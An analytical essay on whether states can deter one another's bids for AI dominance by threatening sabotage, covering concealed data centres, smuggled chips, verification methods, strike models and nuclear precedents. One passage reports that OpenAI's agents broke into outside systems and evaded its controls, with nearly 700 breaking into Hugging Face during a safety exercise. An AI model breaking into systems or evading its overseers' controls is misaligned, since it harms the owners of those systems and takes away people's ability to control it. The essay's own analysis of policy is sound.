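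A smelter would disguise a data centre fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the largest smelters draw 1.2 to 1.6 GW. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would add only about a tenth to that, and a smelter already gives off a lot of heat. A site may also be able to generate its own electricity in secret. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. They also warn that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other tunnels.

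A concealed data centre would still give off heat, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers infrared imaging a particularly promising way to find one. The sea would absorb the heat much better, and Teague and colleagues doubt that satellites would detect the warmth except in shallow, calm water. They also find that powering and cooling a large underwater cluster is feasible with current engineering.

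Maintenance is the main obstacle under water. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Many of the faults require someone to unplug or clean a part, which is difficult in a sealed capsule on the seabed. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but Teague and colleagues still expect severe delays. Laying the power cable would also require one of the world's perhaps 20 to 30 specialised ships, which ordinary tracking systems follow. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to choose a site on land, either underground or disguised as an industrial facility.

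Harithas, writing for CSIS, thinks the United States might not discover major Chinese advances until one to two years after they happen. This is a guess based on China's reasons for secrecy, as Harithas cites no past case of such a delay. But a delay that long would be very dangerous if automated research moved quickly.

### Spreading one training run over many places

A developer might avoid building a giant site. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every step, which is why developers put them close together. Newer methods let each group of chips train its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their results, so the links between groups can be much slower.

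*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compared the bandwidth that ordinary training and the new method need for a small model trained across two data centres. In one set of tests, keeping the chips busy 90% of the time required a connection of 183 gigabits a second with ordinary training and three with the new method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a model with 12 billion parameters, trained by the new method across four regions of the United States, matched the quality of single-site training on standard tests. Frontier models are much larger, but this is good evidence that the technique works in practice.

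Linking a few giant data centres makes a project harder to stop but doesn't hide it. If a missile destroyed one of them, the training run would lose that site's chips and most recent work, but the other sites could continue. Epoch AI found that a 10 GW training run spread across many sites and thousands of kilometres is feasible, but expects developers to build bigger single sites first. Satellites could still see all of these sites.

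To hide a run, a developer would have to divide it among sites too small to notice. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated this with at most 16 H100 equivalents per site and household-quality internet connections. A run of 10^25 calculations, the level at which European law requires safety evaluations, would take 34 sites and about $31 million of hardware, which many companies could afford.

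Getting near the frontier costs much more. Rahman estimates that a training run of 10^26 calculations would take about 4,700 sites, $3.8 billion of hardware and up to two years. The resulting model would be only as good as one trained at an efficient single site with about a fifth of the compute. This estimate is a long extrapolation, since the largest published run of this kind used about 1/200 as much compute. The sites would also need thousands of rooms, many technicians and a steady supply of replacement parts, any of which could expose the project.

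Volunteers and companies are already training models over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that such training is growing about twentyfold a year, but concludes that these developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. A state could buy more chips than they can, but training over the internet would be just as inefficient for it.

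### Smuggled chips

A secret project also needs chips that nobody is tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, so the lower end of the range is fairly solid. The rest is inferred from estimates of what the investigators missed.

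These chips are missing from American records, but many may be in ordinary commercial data centres that satellites can see. To use them in one secret project, Beijing would have to take them from their buyers and make different types work together. Even with all 660,000, the project would have less than half the computing power of Colossus 2. CSIS's Harithas expects this kind of patchwork to keep China competitive for a while, but to fail once a single frontier model needs millions of chips.

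### Doing the same with fewer chips

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project has to hide. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips today, and efficiency triples every year while the run's length stays the same. The number of chips needed after t years is

100,000 / 3^t

The run needs about 33,000 chips after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three. After about 25 months it drops below 10,000 chips, roughly the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. More efficient chips reduce its power draw further. If today's run draws 150 MW and performance per watt improves by 1.6 times a year, the same run would draw about 1.4 MW in three years, similar to a hospital or a hotel.

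However, the developer would then have a model that was at the frontier three years earlier. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* reports that the compute used in frontier training has been growing four- to fivefold a year. If that continued for three years, the largest runs would use as much computation as 6.4 million to 12.5 million of today's chips, at least 1,700 times as much as the hidden run on 3,700 chips. They would benefit from the better algorithms too. If today's models can't give a state decisive dominance, secretly reproducing one in 2029 won't either.

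A moving frontier also limits how long a secret run can usefully last. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth doing:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. A run longer than T is wasteful, because one started later with better equipment and more money would overtake it. At present rates, T is about four and a half months. If an international agreement slowed all three, as Rahman assumes one might, T would be about two years.

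If deterrence works and the leading states slow down, a hidden project stops falling further behind the frontier. It can also train for about five times as long on the same chips. Secrecy is therefore more useful when everyone else is holding back than during a race, which is a problem for MAIM.

### Ways of checking

Counting chips is the most practical remedy. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, three firms make the memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, and that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today. The inspectors would also have to work in China's own factories. Huawei, for example, supplied 1.9 million AI chips over 2024 and 2025, according to CSIS.

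Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but that doesn't establish which buildings the chips are in. A full count would depend on the parties to an agreement honestly declaring their chips when it began, and then on searches for any they had left out.

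Power companies' records could help with those searches, if a government agreed to share them. They work best for large sites, and a site with its own generator doesn't appear in them. Cryptocurrency miners, cold stores and telephone exchanges use electricity at a steady rate, as data centres do, so investigators would have to check many innocent customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining satellite images with visits to suspicious buildings, records from suppliers and tamper-evident cameras. Inspectors would also check declared data centres for hidden rooms. Nuclear inspectors already use similar cameras, so the main obstacle to much of this is getting states to allow it.

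Human sources can reveal what no sensor can, including how a laboratory uses its chips and how good its models are. Scher and Thiergart rate this method as highly feasible and ready within a year. It is more useful against larger and longer projects. Suppose 200 people know a secret and each has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in any year. The chance that at least one of them reveals it is 63% in the first year and 87% over two years. A small, loyal team under close surveillance would be much less likely to leak, and China can watch its researchers more closely than America can.

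Methods for verifying what chips are doing are the least developed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a device that would split the light in a cluster's optical fibres, so that inspectors could record fingerprints of the data passing through and later check them against the work the owner had declared. The owner wouldn't have to reveal the model. The device is still a design, though a demonstration version would take a small team of engineers a few months. IFP, a Washington think tank, has recommended test beds and a fully verifiable data centre to develop such tools. It also wants intelligence agencies to find ways of monitoring compute without the other side's cooperation.

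Cost would probably not prevent the United States and China from verifying a deal on AI. Rodriguez and Cox summarise a plan by the AI Futures Project for such a deal. They report that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The plan also estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare.

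Imperfect checks can still discourage cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses a rule from cryptography: cheats who need to stay hidden are deterred when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, is greater than the gain from cheating. If the loss is four times the gain, any chance of detection above 25% is enough. But the checks would have to be very good under MAIM, because the gain is enormous and a cheat may lose little more than the project.

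### How large could a covert project be?

The published estimates measure slightly different things.

| Source | Size | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Below about 10,000 H100 equivalents | One site that satellites may miss even without a disguise |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents | One deliberately concealed site, which nobody can rule out |
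| Koopmanschap and Barten | About a million chips | A rough ceiling, from the chips that have no known owner |
| AI Futures Project | 1.5 million H100 equivalents | Median estimate of what China could divert before a deal |

The last estimate, quoted by a commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, comes from the same plan for a verified deal. According to this estimate, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous proof. The figure of 1.5 million chips doesn't allow for the chance that somebody finds the project later. It also assumes a future with far more chips, because 1.5 million falls within that range only if the world has more than 100 million, compared with about 44 million in mid-2026.

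Today, a state could plausibly hide about 100,000 H100 equivalents at one site, or about 0.2% of the world's AI compute, if it did everything well. Hiding a million across many sites, or about 2% of the world's AI compute, seems close to the limit.

A secret project with 100,000 H100 equivalents would need algorithms about 15 times as efficient as the leader's to match a training run that used all of Colossus 2. If efficiency triples every year, that is a lead of nearly two and a half years. Stealing the leader's methods would only make the project's algorithms as efficient as the leader's. With a million H100 equivalents, the project would need a lead of about four months, which is much more plausible, but it would be far harder to hide. A hidden project is therefore unlikely to achieve a decisive surprise while the leaders keep building, unless its researchers discover something that nobody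 else has.

These limits don't apply to a state that secretly uses its known data centres for a bid. The United States could switch Colossus 2 to automated research, and satellite images would still show the same buildings and fans. China would have to learn of the switch from people or hacked computers inside the laboratories. It probably could at present, but it will lose much of its view of American AI if the laboratories reach the highest level of security.

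## When would a state gain by acting first?

A government that suspects its rival of secretly using known data centres for a bid for dominance can act first in two ways. It can attack the rival's project, or it can rush to finish its own AI before the rival attacks or finishes first. MAIM depends on the threat of attack, but a state that takes this threat seriously also has a reason to rush.

A state gains little by attacking a rival's data centres merely because it expects an attack on its own. Destroying missiles before launch protects the attacker's cities, but destroying data centres leaves the rival's missiles, bombers and hackers untouched, so the attacker's own data centres are probably in more danger afterwards. The main motive for attacking is preventive, because the state fears what the rival will be able to do later, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write of "preventive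 sabotage". Hacking is a partial exception, since a spy agency that expects to lose its access to a laboratory may decide to use it while it can.

### Why a promise is not enough

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so it is puzzling that rational governments ever fight. Delaney illustrates this with two imaginary countries in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* If Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville, Weakville could hand over 80% of the expected spoils, and both would be better off than if they had fought. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that such deals fail for two main reasons.

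One problem is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to exaggerate. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same fighters over a parade more than once to make its air force look bigger. AI makes this problem worse because a rival can use satellites to count buildings but not to measure a model's abilities. Delaney thinks openness would usually reduce the risk of war, although a government that learned how far ahead its rival was might become more frightened.

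The other reason is that a rising state cannot commit itself to not using its future power (the commitment problem). Suppose two states have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year, and the winner of a war this year would take both. The declining state would have a 70% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The declining state expects 130 from war (70% of 200, minus 10), and the rising state expects 50. Both would prefer a peaceful split of 140 and 60. But the declining state can receive at most 100 this year, so the rising state has to promise it 40 next year. By then the declining state would have only a 10% chance of winning and would expect to gain nothing by fighting (10% of 100, minus 10). The declining state attacks this year because it foresees that the rising state will have no reason to keep its promise.

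The states in this example are fully informed. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, credit Robert Powell with the standard demonstration that a shift in power can cause war even between such states. But the shift has to be large. If the declining state still had a 40% chance of winning next year, it could obtain 30 by threatening to fight, and peace would be as good for it as war.

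A decisive lead in AI would be one of the largest shifts in power imaginable. Delaney thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone has a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. One reader of his essay, who had spent time on the same question, put the chance below 10%. Fearon is also sceptical. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), where he argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, the shift in power may be too small to cause the kind of war his theory explains.

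Patell and Guest give two reasons why a promise of restraint would be hard to believe. The first is the size of the prize. A government normally keeps its word partly to protect its reputation, but a state that dominated everyone else would hardly need a reputation. The second is that governments change. Even if Chinese leaders trusted the current American president, they would have to trust his successors too, and none of these presidents would have held that much power before.

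### When does an attack pay?

The earlier inequality for whether an attack is worth making can also show how suspicious a government has to be before it attacks. Here q is the chance that the rival will come to dominate, L the harm of being dominated, s the chance that a strike prevents it, and K the expected cost of the strike, including any war that follows. The strike pays when

q > K / (sL)

With L at 100, K at 20 and s at 0.8, the government should attack if it thinks domination is more than 25% likely. If the rival has hidden some of its sites, so that a strike works only 40% of the time, the threshold rises to 50%.

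Hiding sites therefore makes a strike less useful, but it also makes the other government more suspicious. Suppose that government was 30% sure its rival would dominate, just enough to justify an attack, and that concealment halves the attack's chance of success. If discovering a hidden site makes the government 45% sure, an attack is no longer justified. If it becomes 65% sure, the case for attacking is stronger than before. Concealment protects a project only if it reduces the attacker's chance of success by a larger factor than it increases the attacker's suspicion.

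A small attack takes much less suspicion to justify. A cyberattack that costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success is worthwhile once suspicion reaches 10%. Some sabotage is therefore likely long before any state would consider firing missiles.

The right moment for a larger strike may be brief, because a strike becomes less effective as the danger becomes clearer. The next table uses invented values for q and s, with L still 100 and K still 20.

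| Stage of the rival's project | Chance of domination (q) | Chance that a strike prevents it (s) | Threshold | Does a strike pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signs | 10% | 90% | 22% | No |
| Rapid progress | 30% | 70% | 29% | Barely |
| Automated research under way | 60% | 40% | 50% | Yes |
| Nearly finished | 90% | 10% | 200% | No |

In the last row, even certainty would not justify an attack. If K were 25 instead of 20, an attack would not be worthwhile at any stage, even for a government that was right about the danger.

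Under the formula, a promise could also help without being fully believable. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use one to crush other countries. If China puts these at 70%, 80% and 60%, q is about 34%, which is above the 25% threshold. If American reassurance lowers the last figure to 40%, q falls to 22% and China no longer gains by attacking. The reassurance may not have to last forever, because China might expect to catch up eventually. Patell and Guest admit that if China were certain about all three, the measures they propose would probably not be enough.

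### The leader may be the likelier attacker

In MAIM, the follower attacks the leader before the leader has superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash examined what would push states towards such attacks in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper from May 2025. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, works through three scenarios and finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to prevent another state's.

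The threshold formula suggests one reason for this. A state that already has AGI may have better cyberweapons and defences, which make its strikes more reliable and reduce its losses from striking. Suppose either state would lose 100 if its rival became a mortal danger. If the leader's strike works 95% of the time and it loses 5 by striking, it needs to be only about 5% sure that the follower will become such a danger. A follower whose strike works 40% of the time and who loses 30 by striking needs to be 75% sure about the leader. The leader probably has less to lose from the follower catching up than the follower has from being dominated, but even if the leader's potential loss is only 30, its threshold is about 18%.

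Burdette and Demelash name four variables that affect whether a state would attack preventively: the expected shift in power, how well the attack would work, what the attacker would stand to lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. According to passages quoted by Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, they think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the changes are fast and the first mover's lead lasts. According to the newsletter, explaining to politicians how powerful AI might become could therefore make them more likely to start a war over it. Advocates of MAIM face the same problem, because MAIM depends on leaders understanding the danger.

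Leaders may be too uncertain to act on such fears. Drawing on past power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons, the RAND paper summarised in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they cannot tell how large or near the danger is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also gives reasons to expect caution, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and a rival's AI programme looks harmless. However, it adds that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a visible intelligence explosion would make a government more willing to take such a risk.

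CNAS, an American think tank, recommends that Washington run a scenario exercise on when and how it would act against a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first, which would be a much less dangerous response. The exercise could show how bad the military options are, but it could also alarm Beijing. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, has already reduced the CNAS report to its most provocative suggestion.

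### Finishing first

The other first move is to complete and deploy an AI before the rival can stop it. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which supplied the nuclear inequality near the start, is mainly about this choice. Tan assumes that time spent on safety research makes the finished AI more likely to stay under human control, with diminishing returns. After a time τ, the chance that the AI is safe is

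π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where λ measures how fast researchers learn. If 12 months of research makes an AI 80% likely to be safe, six months makes it about 55% likely.

Tan's model doesn't include attacks, but adding them shows how a threat of sabotage could backfire. Suppose the leader can deploy after six or 12 months, and each month before deployment there is some chance that a rival permanently disables the project.

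| Monthly chance of a disabling attack | Deploy after 12 months: safe / catastrophe | Deploy after 6 months: safe / catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% / 20% | 55% / 45% |
| 5% | 43% / 11% | 41% / 33% |
| 10% | 23% / 6% | 29% / 24% |

With no threat of attack, the longer schedule is clearly better. If the risk of attack is 5% a month, the two schedules give the leader almost the same chance of safe success, and at 10% the shorter one gives it a better chance. A leader that cares mostly about winning would then halve its safety research and accept about four times the risk of catastrophe. A leader that gives enough weight to the catastrophe would still choose the longer schedule, or give up the project, which is the purpose of MAIM.

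Tan argues that the catastrophe may carry no weight at all. Two states race to deploy an AI worth V, and deploying it costs I. If the AI is safe, the first to deploy takes everything. If it is not, both suffer a catastrophe D. The payoffs are

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The follower suffers the catastrophe just as the leader does, so this term cancels when a state compares leading with following. It prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is. But deploying is better than having no AI at all only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires

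V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". With I at 1 and π at 0.8, it runs from 1.25 to 26.25 when D is 100, and from 1.25 to 251.25 when D is 1,000. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which states deploy an AI they would be better off without. In the nuclear case, a larger D does deter, because a state that waits survives.

A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to rush. Suppose it thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If D is 100, deploying first reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 10, so the state would deploy even if the AI had no other value.

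Tan suggests two remedies. The first is a deposit that any developer would forfeit by deploying an uncertified AI. The deposit would have to be 2D to restrain the race fully, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay that if D means global ruin. The second is to share the prize. In the example with D at 100, the loser would have to receive about 49% of it. But the winner would have to hand over this share after becoming dominant, so prize-sharing has the same commitment problem as any other promise.

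Tan thinks monitoring helps at first, because a state that can see its rival is far behind has no need to hurry. Near the end of the race, monitoring could make things worse, because a follower that sees the leader about to finish may deploy an unsafe AI in desperation. MAIM needs rivals to see each other's progress, so its proponents would have to worry about this risk too.

Tan's result depends on the rival deploying an equally dangerous AI if the first state holds back. Under MAIM, the first state can also attack. Suppose V is 10, and a strike lowers the attacker's payoff by 20 and has an 80% chance of stopping the rival permanently. If the strike succeeds, neither state deploys anything, and if it fails, the attacker becomes the follower.

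| Choice | Payoff if D is 100 | Payoff if D is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −13 | −193 |
| Let the rival deploy | −20 | −200 |
| Attack | −24 | −60 |

With the smaller catastrophe, the state still rushes to deploy. The larger one does change its choice, but it leads the state to attack its rival rather than wait. The example overstates the gain from attacking, because a real strike would probably only delay the rival.

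### Could holding back be the selfish choice?

A second model gives a more hopeful result. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause to make their AI as safe as possible. Pausing slows a state down, but it may still win.

A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs both states C. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W measures how much the winner takes. The last ingredient, σ, is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. Putting evenly matched states into Roussel and colleagues' formulas gives these values:

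| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A mutual pause can hold if C is above | Each state pauses whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Both pause if they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races if it doesn't. More uncertainty or a smaller prize makes pausing easier.

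In an unequal contest, the leader can prefer to pause while the follower prefers to race. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, with W at 1, σ at 0.1 and C at 2. The leader then prefers to pause whatever the follower does, but the follower prefers to race because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. This gives the leader a reason to threaten the follower's data centres, though Roussel and colleagues don't include attacks in their model.

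Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about whether the size of the catastrophe matters, because they make different assumptions about what one state's restraint achieves. Tan assumes that the rival deploys anyway, so waiting leaves the danger unchanged. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses might still win with a safer AI, so its restraint reduces the danger. In the first row of the table, pausing alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, which is why C has to be so high before a state will pause without trusting its rival.

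RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* lies between the two. As Tan summarises it, stable cooperation is possible when the cost of losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that this describes the choice before a race begins, while his own model starts with the race already under way. So it matters whether China is racing at all. CNAS finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but, unlike in Silicon Valley, is not the AI community's guiding aim. If so, Tan's assumption that both sides are already racing doesn't fit the present very well.

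Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite expert statements, safety summits and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is weak evidence about what governments will do. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and it treats the race as a single choice. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of moves by the United States and China, which leaves more room for each side to respond to the other.

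*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for a US race to superintelligence implies that China has strong reason to use force before the United States succeeds. That case assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states will do what they must to survive. The paper also objects that racing would make humans more likely to lose control of the AI and would undermine liberal democracy. Roussel and colleagues describe Katzke and Futerman's view as a "trust dilemma", in which both states prefer mutual restraint and each races only because it fears that the other will.

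This argument works well against someone who is certain that the prize is decisive. It works less well against someone who thinks China doubts this and therefore won't attack. The United States might then gamble on winning before China changes its mind.

### What states did about nuclear programmes

No state has openly bombed another's AI project to prevent dominance, so nuclear programmes provide the closest comparison. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in October 1964. In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest. According to a State Department study the next year, the United States probably could not be sure of finding every important site, and a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In terms of the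 threshold, s was too low and L was not high enough. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack.

The Soviet Union considered its own attack in 1969, after deadly clashes on the Chinese border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. Moscow never carried one out. By then China had a small nuclear arsenal, which made an attack riskier, and a war with such a large country would have been dangerous even without those weapons.

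Israel faced much better odds in Iraq. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the target was a single building that depended on a foreign supplier. But Iraq then put far more effort into secretly enriching uranium. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a much larger programme than foreign governments had expected, though it had not yet produced a bomb. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed Iraq or drove it to try harder.

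The attacks on Iran lasted longer and hit many more targets. Israel began bombing nuclear sites and killing scientists and commanders on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined in on 22 June. American estimates of how long this set back Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. Afterwards inspectors could not account for roughly 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so the strikes had damaged the programme but made what was left harder to monitor. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, and Iran's retaliation included the strikes on Amazon's data centres. The second war had wider aims than the first, but it shows that the effort and losses involved in one raid can be a poor guide to those of the whole campaign.

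In all these cases, the states that attacked chose targets without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each considered attacking China but held back, even though China was far weaker than either. These cases give reason to doubt that China or the United States would bomb the other's data centres. But neither Washington nor Moscow believed that a Chinese bomb would let China rule the world, and a government that believed superintelligence would give a rival that power might accept much greater risks.

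*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, tested the motives statistically, using cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. This was more likely when the two had already fought each other, when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies diverged. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that states would accept serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and their foreign policies differ widely today. The finding about autocracies, if it carries over to AI, makes an American attack on China more likely than a Chinese attack on the United States, but here again MAIM depends most on the threat of a Chinese attack.

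*Attacking the Atom* (2011) found that some attacks on nuclear facilities slowed the programmes, though with limited success. Attacks on data centres would probably cause less delay. Iraq never replaced its destroyed reactor, but a country whose compute doubles every year could replace most of its destroyed chips within a year, as long as the factories that make them were still working.

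## Are governments accepting this vulnerability or removing it?

If the threat of attack were deterring governments or AI companies, it should show in their actions. A deterred government would slow its most ambitious projects, or at least avoid the steps most likely to alarm its rival. Actions are better evidence than speeches because a leader who gave in to a threat would have good reason not to admit it.

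### Spending, strategies and pauses

American companies are not slowing down. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites projections that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will pass a trillion dollars by 2027. The obstacles it lists to building more at home include slow grid connections, permits, shortages of equipment and skilled labour, and local opposition that has led some counties to suspend construction, but it does not list fear of a Chinese attack.

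This spending doesn't refute MAIM by itself, since Hendrycks expects states to keep competing in ordinary AI while leaving superintelligence alone. A country could build many AI data centres and still refrain from fully automating AI research. But its leaders would then have little reason to announce that they were racing for superintelligence, which is roughly what American leaders have done. On 20 November 2026 President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the same day that the United States was ahead in the "SI race" and had to stay there, according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026).

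SI stands for superintelligence, but the Trump administration now uses the term for all kinds of AI, so Trump may have been talking about the whole industry. If a government calls everything it builds superintelligence, its rival in a standoff can't use the word to mark what it won't tolerate. If Trump meant the term literally, he was accepting the first premise of MAIM, that the prize is decisive, and concluding that America should race.

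The US administration's AI plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, treats the risk of attack as a reason for better security and calls for data centres that can protect the government's most sensitive work from the most capable states. China's plan of 2017 set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Neither plan proposes holding back because a rival might attack.

Xi Jinping sounds more cautious about AI than Trump, but the danger he describes is not the vulnerability of data centres. Before their September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). When the two met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said their countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump,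 calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

Some developers stopped training in 2026 for reasons other than the threat of sabotage. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in August and again in September, after its own AI agents had broken into outside systems or evaded its controls. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts the best-known case, in which nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. OpenAI said it needed better safeguards before resuming. Fear of losing control can therefore stop a training run for a while, but these pauses are not evidence that OpenAI feared sabotage by a foreign state.

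The US government's most visible effort to slow China relies on export controls. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced AI chips remotely, under an interim rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Export controls carry much less risk of war than sabotage does, but because they restrain the country that is behind, they don't supply the threat to the leader that MAIM requires.

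None of this proves that deterrence would fail. China does not appear to have publicly threatened American data centres, and the United States can't be expected to give way to a threat nobody has made. Both governments are behaving as one would expect if MAIM doesn't work, but also as one would expect if it hasn't started yet. The second explanation is closer to what Hendrycks told Frazier in 2025.

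### What Iran's threat did to Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates has faced an explicit threat. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site's location had not been public. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

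Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned 5 GW campus and should provide 1 GW for about $30 billion. G42, an AI company controlled by the Emirati national security adviser, leads the project. Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after Iran started firing at the Gulf states, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Four people familiar with the matter said a network of data centres across the country would probably replace the single campus. The officials were also considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Some buildings might go underground, and the most sensitive data, such as the armed forces', might be stored inside mountains in the north and north-east.

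The first phase of the UAE's AI mega-campus is expected to go ahead with some extra protection. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) presents the changes as a victory for Iran, but "dismantle" is an exaggeration. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. Reuters relied on anonymous sources and could not establish how close the government was to a final plan or what the changes would cost.

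The Emirates isn't seeking dominance, so this is only an indirect test of MAIM. But it responded to the threat by protecting the project and continuing with it. Hendrycks and Khoja could still count the money spent on protection as a partial success for MAIM. Spreading out a cluster also slows training, as Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* points out, though newer methods reduce the delay.

Dispersal makes it harder to destroy all of a country's computing power, but it also stretches air defences, which makes it easier to hit at least one site. Suppose the country has 100 interceptors, each of which stops one drone. If they all guard a single campus, they defeat an attack by 80 drones. If the country divides them equally among ten sites, an attacker can send all 80 drones to one site and get 70 through, but this puts only a tenth of the computing power at risk. An attacker would need to send 170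 drones to get 70 through to the single campus, but those 70 would threaten all the computing power.

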